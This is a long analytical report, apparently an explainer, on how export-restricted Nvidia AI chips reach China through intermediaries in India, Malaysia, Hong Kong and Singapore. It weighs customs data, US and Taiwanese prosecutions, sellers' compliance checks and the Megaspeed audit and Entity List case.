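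If each server held eight GPUs, Shreya sold more than 8,000 H100s, far more than the few hundred chips probably in C4ADS's 50 shipments. The sales show that an Indian company from an unrelated industry could obtain restricted chips in bulk and re-export them, but they are not evidence of a route to China because the customers were Russian. Nover points out that India does not apply US sanctions, so it is unclear what Washington could do about such a seller.

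Neither Beehive nor Shreya appears in these accounts as a direct supplier to China. C4ADS lists India among the countries the 50 shipments passed through, so it presumably has records of other Indian exporters.

### Malaysia

United Despatch Agent is a freight forwarder that specialises in electronics and offers "end-to-end" logistics. A forwarder collects goods from a client, books space on a plane and often prepares the customs declaration. It may know only what is on the client's invoice about the cargo. Malaysia Airlines flew the two consignments to China.

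All Eyes on Wagner argues that using a forwarder adds a layer of plausible deniability. It certainly makes the seller harder to find, but companies hire forwarders for nearly every kind of air cargo, so hiring one is not suspicious in itself. A forwarder can still be liable under US law if it moves goods knowing that the shipment is a violation. United Despatch Agent's correspondence with the client could show whether it knew of any problem, but that correspondence is not public.

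The contents of the shipment are also uncertain. All Eyes on Wagner interprets "A100 GPU baseboard" as a single A100 card, but a baseboard can hold up to eight A100s. The shipment could also have been a board without GPUs, sent as a spare part.

The second label, "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", describes a product that doesn't exist. That is reasonable grounds for an inspection, but the box could have held either an H100 or a gaming card.

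The answer may matter less to the shipment's legality than it first seems, because some gaming cards are restricted too. Nvidia told investors that the October 2023 rule affected the GeForce RTX 4090 along with the A100 and H100, as The Investor reported in *US restricts China's access to some NVIDIA chips, Vietnam consequently impacted*. A box of RTX 4090s bound for Chengdu would therefore have been a problem, unlike a box of weaker gaming cards.

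The declared value would help distinguish an H100, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, from a gaming card, which usually costs a few thousand at most. A low value would not rule out an H100, since a smuggler could understate the price, but a high value would be hard to explain if the box held a single gaming card.

Even less is known about the buyer, Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, than about the seller. All Eyes on Wagner could find no trace of the company beyond an address in Chengdu's High-Tech Zone. It notes that the zone is a national centre for AI development and suggests that the GPUs could have benefited Huawei's AI computing centre in the city.

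This is guesswork based on a shared neighbourhood. The computing centre has a reported capacity of 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion operations a second. If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, eight A100s would add about 2.5 petaflops, which is less than 1 per cent. Huawei also designs its own AI chips. A small company that wanted one server, or a dealer planning to resell it, would be a more plausible customer for a consignment of this size.

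### Hong Kong

US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter who sends an H100 there without a licence breaks those rules, whatever happens to the chip next.

The reasons for using Hong Kong are commercial. When Suzhou Etron announced in September 2025 that it would put another US$30 million into ELB, it praised the city's free-port status and efficient customs, and said that it settles most of its business in US dollars. The money was to pay for materials, equipment and outsourced processing. ELB's address is a room in an office block in the commercial district of Tsim Sha Tsui, which fits a company that handles orders and payments. If the A100s were put into use, it was probably somewhere else.

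Thousands of legitimate trading companies work this way. A Hong Kong trader may buy from a factory in one country and sell to a customer in another without opening the box. The same arrangement is useful to someone diverting chips, because the record in Vietnam ends with the Hong Kong company and the journey to the mainland appears in another jurisdiction's records as a separate transaction. The trail All Eyes on Wagner followed in Vietnam stops at the Hong Kong company, so its argument that the chips went on to Suzhou is based on who owns ELB.

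A trader told Swanson and Fu about the missing leg, a shipment from Hong Kong to the mainland of servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The trader showed them photographs and a message arranging delivery in April 2024 for US$103 million. That would be nearly eight times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments combined, but the figure comes from the trader, and Swanson and Fu do not say how the servers had reached Hong Kong.

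They also visited an electronics market in Shenzhen, just across the border, where one vendor offered to get the chips within two weeks and another said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. These dealers sell to the next buyer in the chain, much as the regional resellers in C4ADS's procurement records sell to universities.

In November 2026, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. Dozens of Chinese vendors on AliExpress, Alibaba's online marketplace, also list H100s, H200s and Blackwell GPUs, typically from stock in Hong Kong or abroad. WireScreen notes that third-party dealers may legally sell such chips to countries outside the US restrictions, so a listing is not proof of an offence.

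Foshan Runli Technology, or Runli Tech, a reseller in southern China, runs a Russian-language Telegram channel. On 12 October 2026 it advertised 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, saying they were in Malaysia and that it planned to ship them to Hong Kong and then to Russia or elsewhere. A month earlier it had offered a single server with eight B300s, also in Malaysia. Runli Tech declined to comment to WireScreen.

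At US$489,000 each, the highest price the Financial Times reported in China for an eight-GPU B200 rack in 2025, the 80 servers would be worth about US$39 million, nearly three times the value of the shipments C4ADS found. But an advertisement costs almost nothing to post, so Runli Tech may not have had the servers. It may have had only an option to buy them from someone else, or a hope of finding them once a customer paid. WireScreen found trade data showing that the company had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years, so it is a real exporter, but this does not confirm that it had stock in Malaysia.

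The posts give a seller's stated plan for the whole journey, which customs records rarely contain. They are also directly relevant to China, although the intended customers were Russian. Runli Tech described some of its equipment as already available in Guangzhou or Shenzhen, both on the mainland. Moving a B300 from Malaysia to Hong Kong also requires a US licence, even if the server leaves for Russia the next day.

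Runli Tech seems to know this, because on 19 November, after the US announced new licence requirements for Malaysia and several other countries, the company warned customers that they could no longer count on re-exporting GPUs legally from Malaysia or Hong Kong. They couldn't have counted on it under the old rules either, at least for the B300s the company advertised in October.

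## How do intermediaries obtain the chips in the first place?

In the main US cases over smuggled Nvidia chips, prosecutors describe people who ordered chips from ordinary suppliers, paid for them and lied about who would use them. None of these cases is about theft. The court papers therefore cover who sold the chips, what the seller asked and what the buyer answered, details that customs records from Vietnam or Malaysia leave out.

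### The sales chain

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs to companies such as server makers and distributors (wholesalers that supply smaller resellers), rather than to the organisations that use them. Server makers sell finished AI servers directly to their biggest customers and reach the rest through distributors and resellers. The chips may pass through only one company between Nvidia and the end user, or through four or five.

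A Southeast Asian company can take part in this chain by ordering from a server maker as a large customer, paying a reseller in the United States, receiving goods on someone else's behalf, or merely appearing on a form. Together, six US prosecutions include examples of all four. For cases without a guilty plea, the table gives only prosecutors' allegations.

| Case | Who dealt with the supplier | Part played by Southeast Asia | Quantity | Status |
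|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | A Southeast Asian company | Buyer and place of storage | US$2.5 billion of servers bought, at least US$510 million of them diverted to China | One guilty plea (October 2026), one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| EarthMade Computer | A reseller in California | Route through Malaysia and Singapore; two Malaysian shipping companies paid | More than US$300 million of servers | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
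| False Thai end users | A man in Atlanta, claiming to act for Thai companies | Names on the order | 750 servers for US$170 million, then 500 more; neither sale went through | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Hao Global | A company in Texas, among others | Singapore as a stop for one shipment | At least US$160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty |
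| ALX Solutions | A company in California | Forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia; a false Singaporean customer | At least 21 shipments | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | A company in Florida | Route through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s; two further exports stopped | Four people charged in November 2025 |

Some of these cases may have progressed since the dates in the last column. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a news summary of 1 December 2026, reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Its five cases include Super Micro, Janford and the Houston investigation that caught Hao Global, but it does not specify which defendants the judgments or the ruling concern.

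### What the seller checks

A careful seller finds out who the buyer is before shipping a restricted chip abroad, using registration papers, accounts and a website. It checks the buyer and its owners against the Entity List and US sanctions lists. It asks the buyer to sign an end-user certificate stating who will use the goods and where. Its staff should also watch for what BIS calls red flags, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination, or a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business. Someone may visit the site if the order is large or doubtful.

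Most of these checks rely on information the buyer chooses to supply. Screening against a list catches only companies that a government has already identified, so a newly founded company will normally pass. A buyer can easily sign a false end-user certificate, which is useful mainly afterwards, when prosecutors can use it as written evidence of a false statement.

A case in Georgia shows how the checks worked on a large order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* sets out the allegations against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York state and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. In June 2023, Kelly allegedly told English that "they" needed more details about his company, its customers and its revenue, and English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier.

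That October, English ordered 750 servers for about US$170 million on behalf of a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than US$20 million towards the order.

The order ran into trouble when English emailed the seller asking to add Zheng and Kelly to a discussion of the coming compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. In early February the chipmaker did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

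Prosecutors name neither company. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, an article in the reseller trade magazine CRN, suggests that the seller was probably Super Micro. The other company, a Californian maker of AI chips, would be Nvidia. If so, Super Micro and Nvidia stopped an order worth nearly 13 times as much as C4ADS's 50 shipments, before anything left the seller.

The review stopped the first deal, but the first warning came from the buyers' carelessness, and prosecutors don't mention any concern about the certificate or the company details. In April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, English went back to the same seller in the name of a second Thai company, asked for 500 servers and signed another certificate. That deal also failed. Prosecutors filed charges almost two years later, and the three men are still only accused.

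An order for US$170 million also justifies a lot of checking, but Nvidia could hardly send someone to look for the customer behind every purchase of eight GPUs.

### Why the checks rarely get past the first customer

ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, allegedly gave false end-user information to suppliers including Super Micro. According to Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China*, a 2023 invoice for more than US$28.4 million listed the chips as going to a customer in Singapore. US export control officers found that no such company existed at the address, but by then the chips appeared to have gone to someone else.

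Even a basic check, such as whether a company exists at its stated address, would have required a supplier in California to send someone to Singapore or pay a local firm to go. In this case the Singaporean company was the customer of the supplier's customer. The supplier had no contract with it and probably no right to inspect its premises. Resellers also have a good commercial reason to hide their customers' names, since a supplier that knew them could sell to those customers directly.

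Timing is a further problem, because a reseller that buys ten servers for stock may not yet know who will use them.

The supplier may also be unable to see the clearest signs of diversion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, ALX sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but received no money from the supposed buyers. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including a Chinese company that sent US$1 million in January 2024. ALX's bank could see who paid and its forwarders could see where the goods went, while Super Micro, the supplier, would have seen an order from a company in California.

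ALX's owners, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, founded the company shortly after the first US controls took effect. Investigators later searched their phones and, according to prosecutors, found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia to avoid US export law. A supplier would not have had access to those messages.

The money was just as odd in the much larger EarthMade case. Greg Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. Prosecutors accuse him of buying restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sending them to Malaysia and Singapore with documents that named permitted end users, and re-exporting them to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that EarthMade received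 more than US$176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024.

Shipping companies normally move servers for a fee and have little use for the servers themselves. A payment that large from a shipping company suggests it was acting for someone else, although a forwarder can lawfully pay on a client's behalf.

Kovar also describes an order from the indictment in which Lui bought 27 restricted servers for about US$7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. An FBI official quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Lui sold to the Chinese government. The public account of the 27 servers does not identify the buyer, so it neither supports nor contradicts that allegation.

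### Buying inside the United States

In four of the six cases, the company that dealt with the supplier was American. This weakens the checks considerably, because a sale between two US companies is not an export and needs no licence, so the seller has less reason to ask where the chips will end up. The buyer then becomes the exporter and is responsible for getting a licence, even though it is the party least likely to apply for one.

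Hao Global is the best-established example because its owner has admitted guilt. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least US$160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than US$50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

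The 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo belong to this case. A check on Singaporean buyers would have missed them, because they only passed through Singapore and no Singaporean company had to persuade Lenovo of anything.

Not all of the US$160 million reached China. The figure includes attempts, and the authorities seized more than US$50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash during the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper.

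Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. According to the complaint against Gong, buyers told suppliers that the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in other countries that needed no licence, and the GPUs then went to several US warehouses to be disguised for export.

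Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the disguised GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. If so, the suppliers' checks on the buyers were less thorough than the recipients' inspection of the chips.

Janford Realtor, a buyer based in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors say that two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned the company and used it as a front. Its name might have been a warning, because a real-estate firm seeking hundreds of data-centre GPUs almost exactly matches BIS's red flag for products that don't fit the buyer's line of business.

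Prosecutors accuse Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, of supplying GPUs for the scheme while knowing that they were for export. His company was licensed to distribute Nvidia GPUs, according to the indictment as reported by Fortune (2025). If the charge is right, the scheme obtained chips from an authorised seller.

The 400 A100s went to China in two exports. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received over US$3.89 million from China, much less than the sums in the Super Micro and EarthMade cases.

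US rules already require more of sellers than many of these suppliers seem to have done. C4ADS notes that BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and that recent rules and guidance list red flags specifically for resellers and distributors. It finds that enforcement gaps remain and recommends stronger, more consistent verification of intermediaries. That would help most in cases like ALX, where a visit to one address exposed the false customer, and less with a purchase like Janford's if the supplier was complicit.

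### When the seller's own staff help

Super Micro's compliance team asked for evidence of the end user and sent auditors to count the servers. According to prosecutors, one of the company's founders helped deceive the team.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which a New York court unsealed in March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of the server maker. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The alleged scheme had four steps:

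1. Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told executives of a Southeast Asian company which servers to order.
2. The company ordered them as if for itself, with false records to show the server maker that it was the end user.
3. The server maker assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
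4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Prosecutors refer to the buyer only as "Company-1". Bloomberg has named it as OBON, a company in Bangkok. In the US case, prosecutors have charged only the three men, not the buyer or Super Micro.

The US$2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The U.S. Department of Justice specifies only that at least US$510 million worth reached China, between late April and mid-May 2025. On the prosecutors' account, the total that reached China is therefore somewhere between US$510 million and US$2.5 billion. News reports often describe the full US$2.5 billion as technology that the men conspired to divert, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) does, and the prosecutors' own headline refers to billions.

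EarthMade's 27 servers cost about US$281,000 each. At that price, US$510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 GPUs if each server held eight. At the US$489,000 that a B200 rack could sell for in China in 2025, it would buy about 8,300 GPUs. Both figures are many times the few hundred chips that C4ADS's 50 shipments probably contained, and the US$510 million in traffic took less than a month.

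Super Micro's auditors visited the buyer's storage sites in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the auditors saw replicas that did not work, and the real servers had already gone to China. At EarthMade's price, 2,107 servers would cost about US$590 million, reasonably close to the US$510 million for the spring, though the models may have differed and some servers may have left at other times.

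An AI server in a warehouse earns nothing and loses value as newer models come out. A company may have to store servers for a while if its data centre isn't ready, but with thousands in storage, the auditors should have asked when and where the buyer meant to use them. It isn't publicly known whether they did.

Government inspectors encountered the same deception in December 2025. According to AsiaOne, the indictment accuses Sun of helping to set up replicas and making false statements to a US Commerce Department officer. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, so prosecutors have better evidence of this episode than of most.

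Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. The deal requires him to testify if asked, according to EconoTimes.

His plea makes it much harder to argue that no diversion took place, but it does not establish what anyone else knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. According to Constantin, Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators. The company has ended Sun's contract and cut ties with Liaw and Chang.

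Taiwanese prosecutors have made similar accusations about staff further up the supply chain. On 24 August 2026, the prosecutors' office in Keelung indicted nine people in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees in Taiwan, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Prosecutors accuse them of helping to forge documents to hide the exports.

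These cases show a weakness in leaving the checks to sellers. A seller's compliance team gets much of its information about a customer from sales staff, who have a reason to want the order approved. The Thai order failed partly because the chip maker, an outside company, made its own enquiries.

### One trade or two?

The average shipment in C4ADS's data was worth US$268,000, slightly less than one of EarthMade's servers. The 27 servers in that order cost more than half as much as all 50 shipments combined. Given this difference in value, the small consignments from Vietnam and Malaysia could belong to a separate trade with its own suppliers and customers.

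Some of the gap arises because a customs entry records one consignment, while an indictment gives the total for a whole scheme. AI servers are heavy, so a large order may be split into many consignments. ALX is accused of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars in at least 21 shipments, which would average roughly a million dollars or more each.

C4ADS's search by chip name is also more likely to find small and careless exporters. A scheme that repacks servers in unmarked boxes, like the one in the Super Micro indictment, could have used the same airports in the same months without appearing among the 50 shipments.

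The customers are a better reason to think there are two trades. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants in the Super Micro case discussed with brokers and the buyer's executives how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Customers seem to have been waiting for those servers. The Chinese universities in C4ADS's procurement records bought only a few chips at a time from local resellers, so they had no use for a broker who deals in thousands of servers. The resellers could have got the chips from almost anywhere.

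The small shipments that All Eyes on Wagner described also consisted mostly of an older chip, the A100, whereas the Super Micro indictment concerns the H100, H200 and B200. Older chips are more likely to come from a reseller's leftover stock or a data centre replacing its equipment, where intermediaries can get them without deceiving a server maker.

Some cases fall between large orders of new servers and small parcels of old cards. The Janford scheme sent 400 A100s, the same model as in the small shipments, through Malaysia and Thailand, but it also tried to export ten supercomputers. Hao Global's baseboards were server parts, like the board that United Despatch Agent sent to Chengdu, but 60 of them travelled at once.

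Epoch AI estimates the volume of chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts from alleged large diversions in 2024 and 2025, then adjusts for false claims and unreported cases. The second starts from the number of dealers in smuggled chips and the size of their sales. The two ranges overlap substantially, as would be expected if dealers are selling the chips that the large schemes bring in. But both ranges are wide, so they could also overlap by chance.

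Intermediaries most likely buy in a single market with several sources of supply. Large schemes serve customers who order chips by the hundred, and some of those chips probably reach dealers as well. The dealers also buy from smaller operators who find a few boards at a time in Vietnam, India or Malaysia. No public document traces a particular chip from a server maker's order book to a small shipment or a university laboratory, so we don't know how many chips pass from the large schemes to the dealers.

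Serial numbers could show how intermediaries obtain the chips. A server maker knows which units it sold to which customer, so investigators who found a unit at a Chinese university could trace it to the first buyer. But they would need to see the hardware, and the university has no obligation to show it to them.

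## Was Megaspeed a route into China or a landlord for Chinese customers?

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, bought restricted chips under its own name and advertised itself as an Nvidia partner. Press reports call it Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS devoted the third part of its study to Megaspeed, describing it as a US$4.6 billion importer with opaque ownership, already under US scrutiny.

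There is good evidence that Megaspeed rented GPUs in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and such rentals were generally lawful. US officials also suspect that it moved some of the hardware into China, which would have required a US licence. Megaspeed denies doing so, and the public evidence is circumstantial.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

According to C4ADS, Megaspeed has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China. An ultimate beneficial owner is a person who controls a company, directly or through other companies. C4ADS's summary does not name the owners or describe their ties, so the claim is hard to assess.

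Company filings show that Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, according to *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed. The two companies list the same director and company secretary, both Singapore citizens.

Megaspeed's connection to the Chinese state comes from its past, through 7Road, a Chinese gaming business that had state ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties*. In Time magazine's *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to "historical Chinese state investment". An old investment is weak evidence of present control, since the investor may have sold its stake.

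Who runs the company now, and from where, matters more. New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and were told that most of the directors were based in China (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The filings that Reuters read a year later list only one director. Either the board had shrunk or the filings omitted some of the people in charge.

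By November 2026 the office seemed to be empty. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that neighbours told AFP they had not seen anyone come or go for months. Megaspeed's Thai company was registered at a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space. This was a very small presence for a buyer of Megaspeed's size, even though a cloud company needs few office staff and can keep its machines in other companies' data centres.

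Ownership could make Megaspeed's imports unlawful even if no chip reached China. If its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, its imports into Malaysia after November 2023 needed licences under the US rule on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Having Chinese shareholders would not be enough to trigger the rule. C4ADS's wording, "may have ties", falls well short of establishing that the parent has its headquarters in China.

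### How much did it import, and from when?

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least US$4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Grunewald. That is about US$34,000 per GPU, close to the US$35,000 implied by the price of EarthMade's servers, so the total probably covers complete servers and not just chips.

C4ADS gives the same US$4.6 billion but dates the imports from 2022. The totals match, which suggests that both figures describe the same purchases. Megaspeed's filings, as reported by AsiaOne, fit the later start date better.

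| Date | Megaspeed's position |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Founded as 7Road International |
| March 2023 | Takes the name Megaspeed International |
| October 2023 | Swiftdata, its present owner, founded |
| 2023 accounts | Assets of US$33 million, no revenue |
| 2024 accounts | Assets of US$3 billion, revenue of US$294 million |

Even if all of the US$33 million was Nvidia hardware bought in 2022, it would be less than 1 per cent of the total, so the choice of start date makes almost no difference to the size of the imports. Some reports say Megaspeed was founded in 2023 because they count from when it took its new name rather than from when it was incorporated.

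The accounts do not make clear who paid for the hardware. Megaspeed spent only US$844,555 on investments in 2024, according to AsiaOne, while its assets grew by almost US$3 billion. It may have bought the servers on credit, leased them, or booked them as stock for resale, in which case the spending would appear under operating cash flow instead of investment.

### The rental business

Megaspeed's website offers time on two Nvidia systems, the HGX H100, built around the eight-GPU baseboard, and the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, rented this kind of hardware from data centres in Southeast Asia. Alibaba also lent Megaspeed money and took the company's Malaysian business as collateral, according to a Financial Times report that Grunewald cites.

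A loan from a customer is not unusual, because a data centre company has to pay for its GPUs long before they bring in revenue, and a customer that wants the capacity may be willing to help. But if Megaspeed failed to repay, Alibaba could end up with a Malaysian business whose chips nobody could have sold to Alibaba without a licence. Grunewald writes that the arrangement looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. A lender with a claim on a business is still not its parent company, and US rules generally allowed the rental if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

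The 2024 accounts fit a rental business reasonably well. A trader that resold billions of dollars' worth of servers would normally show large sales and few assets at the end of the year, and Megaspeed reported the opposite. But the accounts do not show where the servers were. A server in Shanghai that Megaspeed owned and leased to a customer could look the same on its balance sheet as one in Malaysia.

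From 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply restricted chips to data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in China. This change does not make Megaspeed's earlier rentals unlawful.

### The 50,000 GPUs Nvidia could not find

US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. A data centre's power supply limits how many GPUs it can run. Grunewald estimates that the US$2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts. At the same ratio, Megaspeed's US$4.6 billion of hardware would have needed more than 180 megawatts. A shortfall in capacity could mean that servers had left the region, but Megaspeed could also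 have been renting undisclosed space or storing servers until a building was ready.

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It located about 86,000 of the 136,000 GPUs and could not find the other 50,000, according to Grunewald. At the average import price, the missing GPUs would be worth about US$1.7 billion, more than 120 times the value of the 50 shipments that C4ADS traced.

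The audit found that those 50,000 GPUs were not at the sites Nvidia had checked. This does not show that they were in China, since an auditor working from an incomplete list of addresses would get the same result.

The sites Nvidia did check are also in some doubt. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Grunewald. Those operators may know the equipment by the name of a subsidiary or a tenant, or the servers may have moved after Nvidia's visit. If neither explanation is right, some of the 86,000 may not have been where Nvidia said they were. Grunewald does not give the number of GPUs Nvidia recorded at those two operators, so the size of any error is unknown.

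Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. In an interview on 29 October 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). He added that he thought the US government had counted them too.

The two statements are not equivalent. If "substantially" all meant 98 per cent, about 2,700 GPUs would still be missing, several times the few hundred that probably travelled in C4ADS's 50 shipments. Nvidia has not said how many it found in the warehouses. If nearly all of the missing 50,000 were there, more than a third of Megaspeed's GPUs were earning nothing at the time, which would be costly for a rental business.

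Warehouse counts are also easier to fake than counts of working machines, as the replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest. Nobody has publicly accused Megaspeed of this. But a list of serial numbers and proof that each machine turned on would be much better evidence than a statement that Nvidia had counted them.

### What the investigators have said

On 24 June 2025, before Nvidia's audit, the US Bureau of Industry and Security carried out a voluntary "post-shipment verification" at Megaspeed to check what had happened to goods after delivery. Alice Huang, then the chief executive, was present, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry does not report what the US officials found.

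Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations when buying servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere the companies hadn't declared. Police interviewed Huang on the day of the US check and impounded her passport.

In February 2026 they found too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and for this they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. This finding makes her a less credible witness, but it does not establish where the servers went. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open in November 2026.

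On 23 November, the US government put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, Fox Business). The seven include Swiftdata and Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

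The government said it listed Megaspeed and six other companies because of a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced chips or would come to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say a diversion took place. Officials can list a company because of what they fear it will do, so the decision is good evidence that they distrust Megaspeed, but not that it had already sent chips to China.

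Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. In a statement on 15 November, it said that no verifiable evidence supported the allegations and that it had hired outside lawyers to look into the media reports, according to Constantin (2026), in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*. The New Indian Express reports that the company was also investigating whether it had complied with export controls. These investigations don't contradict the denial, but it would be more persuasive if the lawyers published their findings.

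### The servers at companies linked to Alice Huang

Better evidence of restricted hardware inside China appeared in December 2026, although it concerns different companies. The New York Times found that nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips had gone to three Chinese companies connected to Alice Huang and her family. They were in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province, according to The Straits Times' version of the story, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026).

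The reporters worked from filings that Chinese companies had made with the central bank when they pledged servers as collateral for loans. The filings described the machines in general terms, such as "AI high-performance servers", and did not mention Nvidia, but they gave serial numbers. The reporters looked up those numbers on the websites of the makers, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, to find out which processors the servers contained.

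A serial number belongs to one machine, so it identifies hardware more reliably than a customs description. A borrower could list servers it did not have or copy serial numbers from elsewhere, but doing so would deceive its lender.

Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell processors, which the United States does not authorise for China. Many of the filings predate President Trump's agreement in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, so the H200s in them cannot have entered under the new policy. Bloomberg had already reported in November that two Chinese firms were using Blackwell chips at a Shanghai site tied to Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026).

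The New York Times connects the servers to Huang through corporate and family ties. For example, a man who appears to be her husband chaired one of the companies, Wuhu Century Longteng, until 2024. These ties do not show that any of the servers came through Megaspeed. The serial numbers alone do not show this either, because they identify each machine and its maker but not the companies that have owned it.

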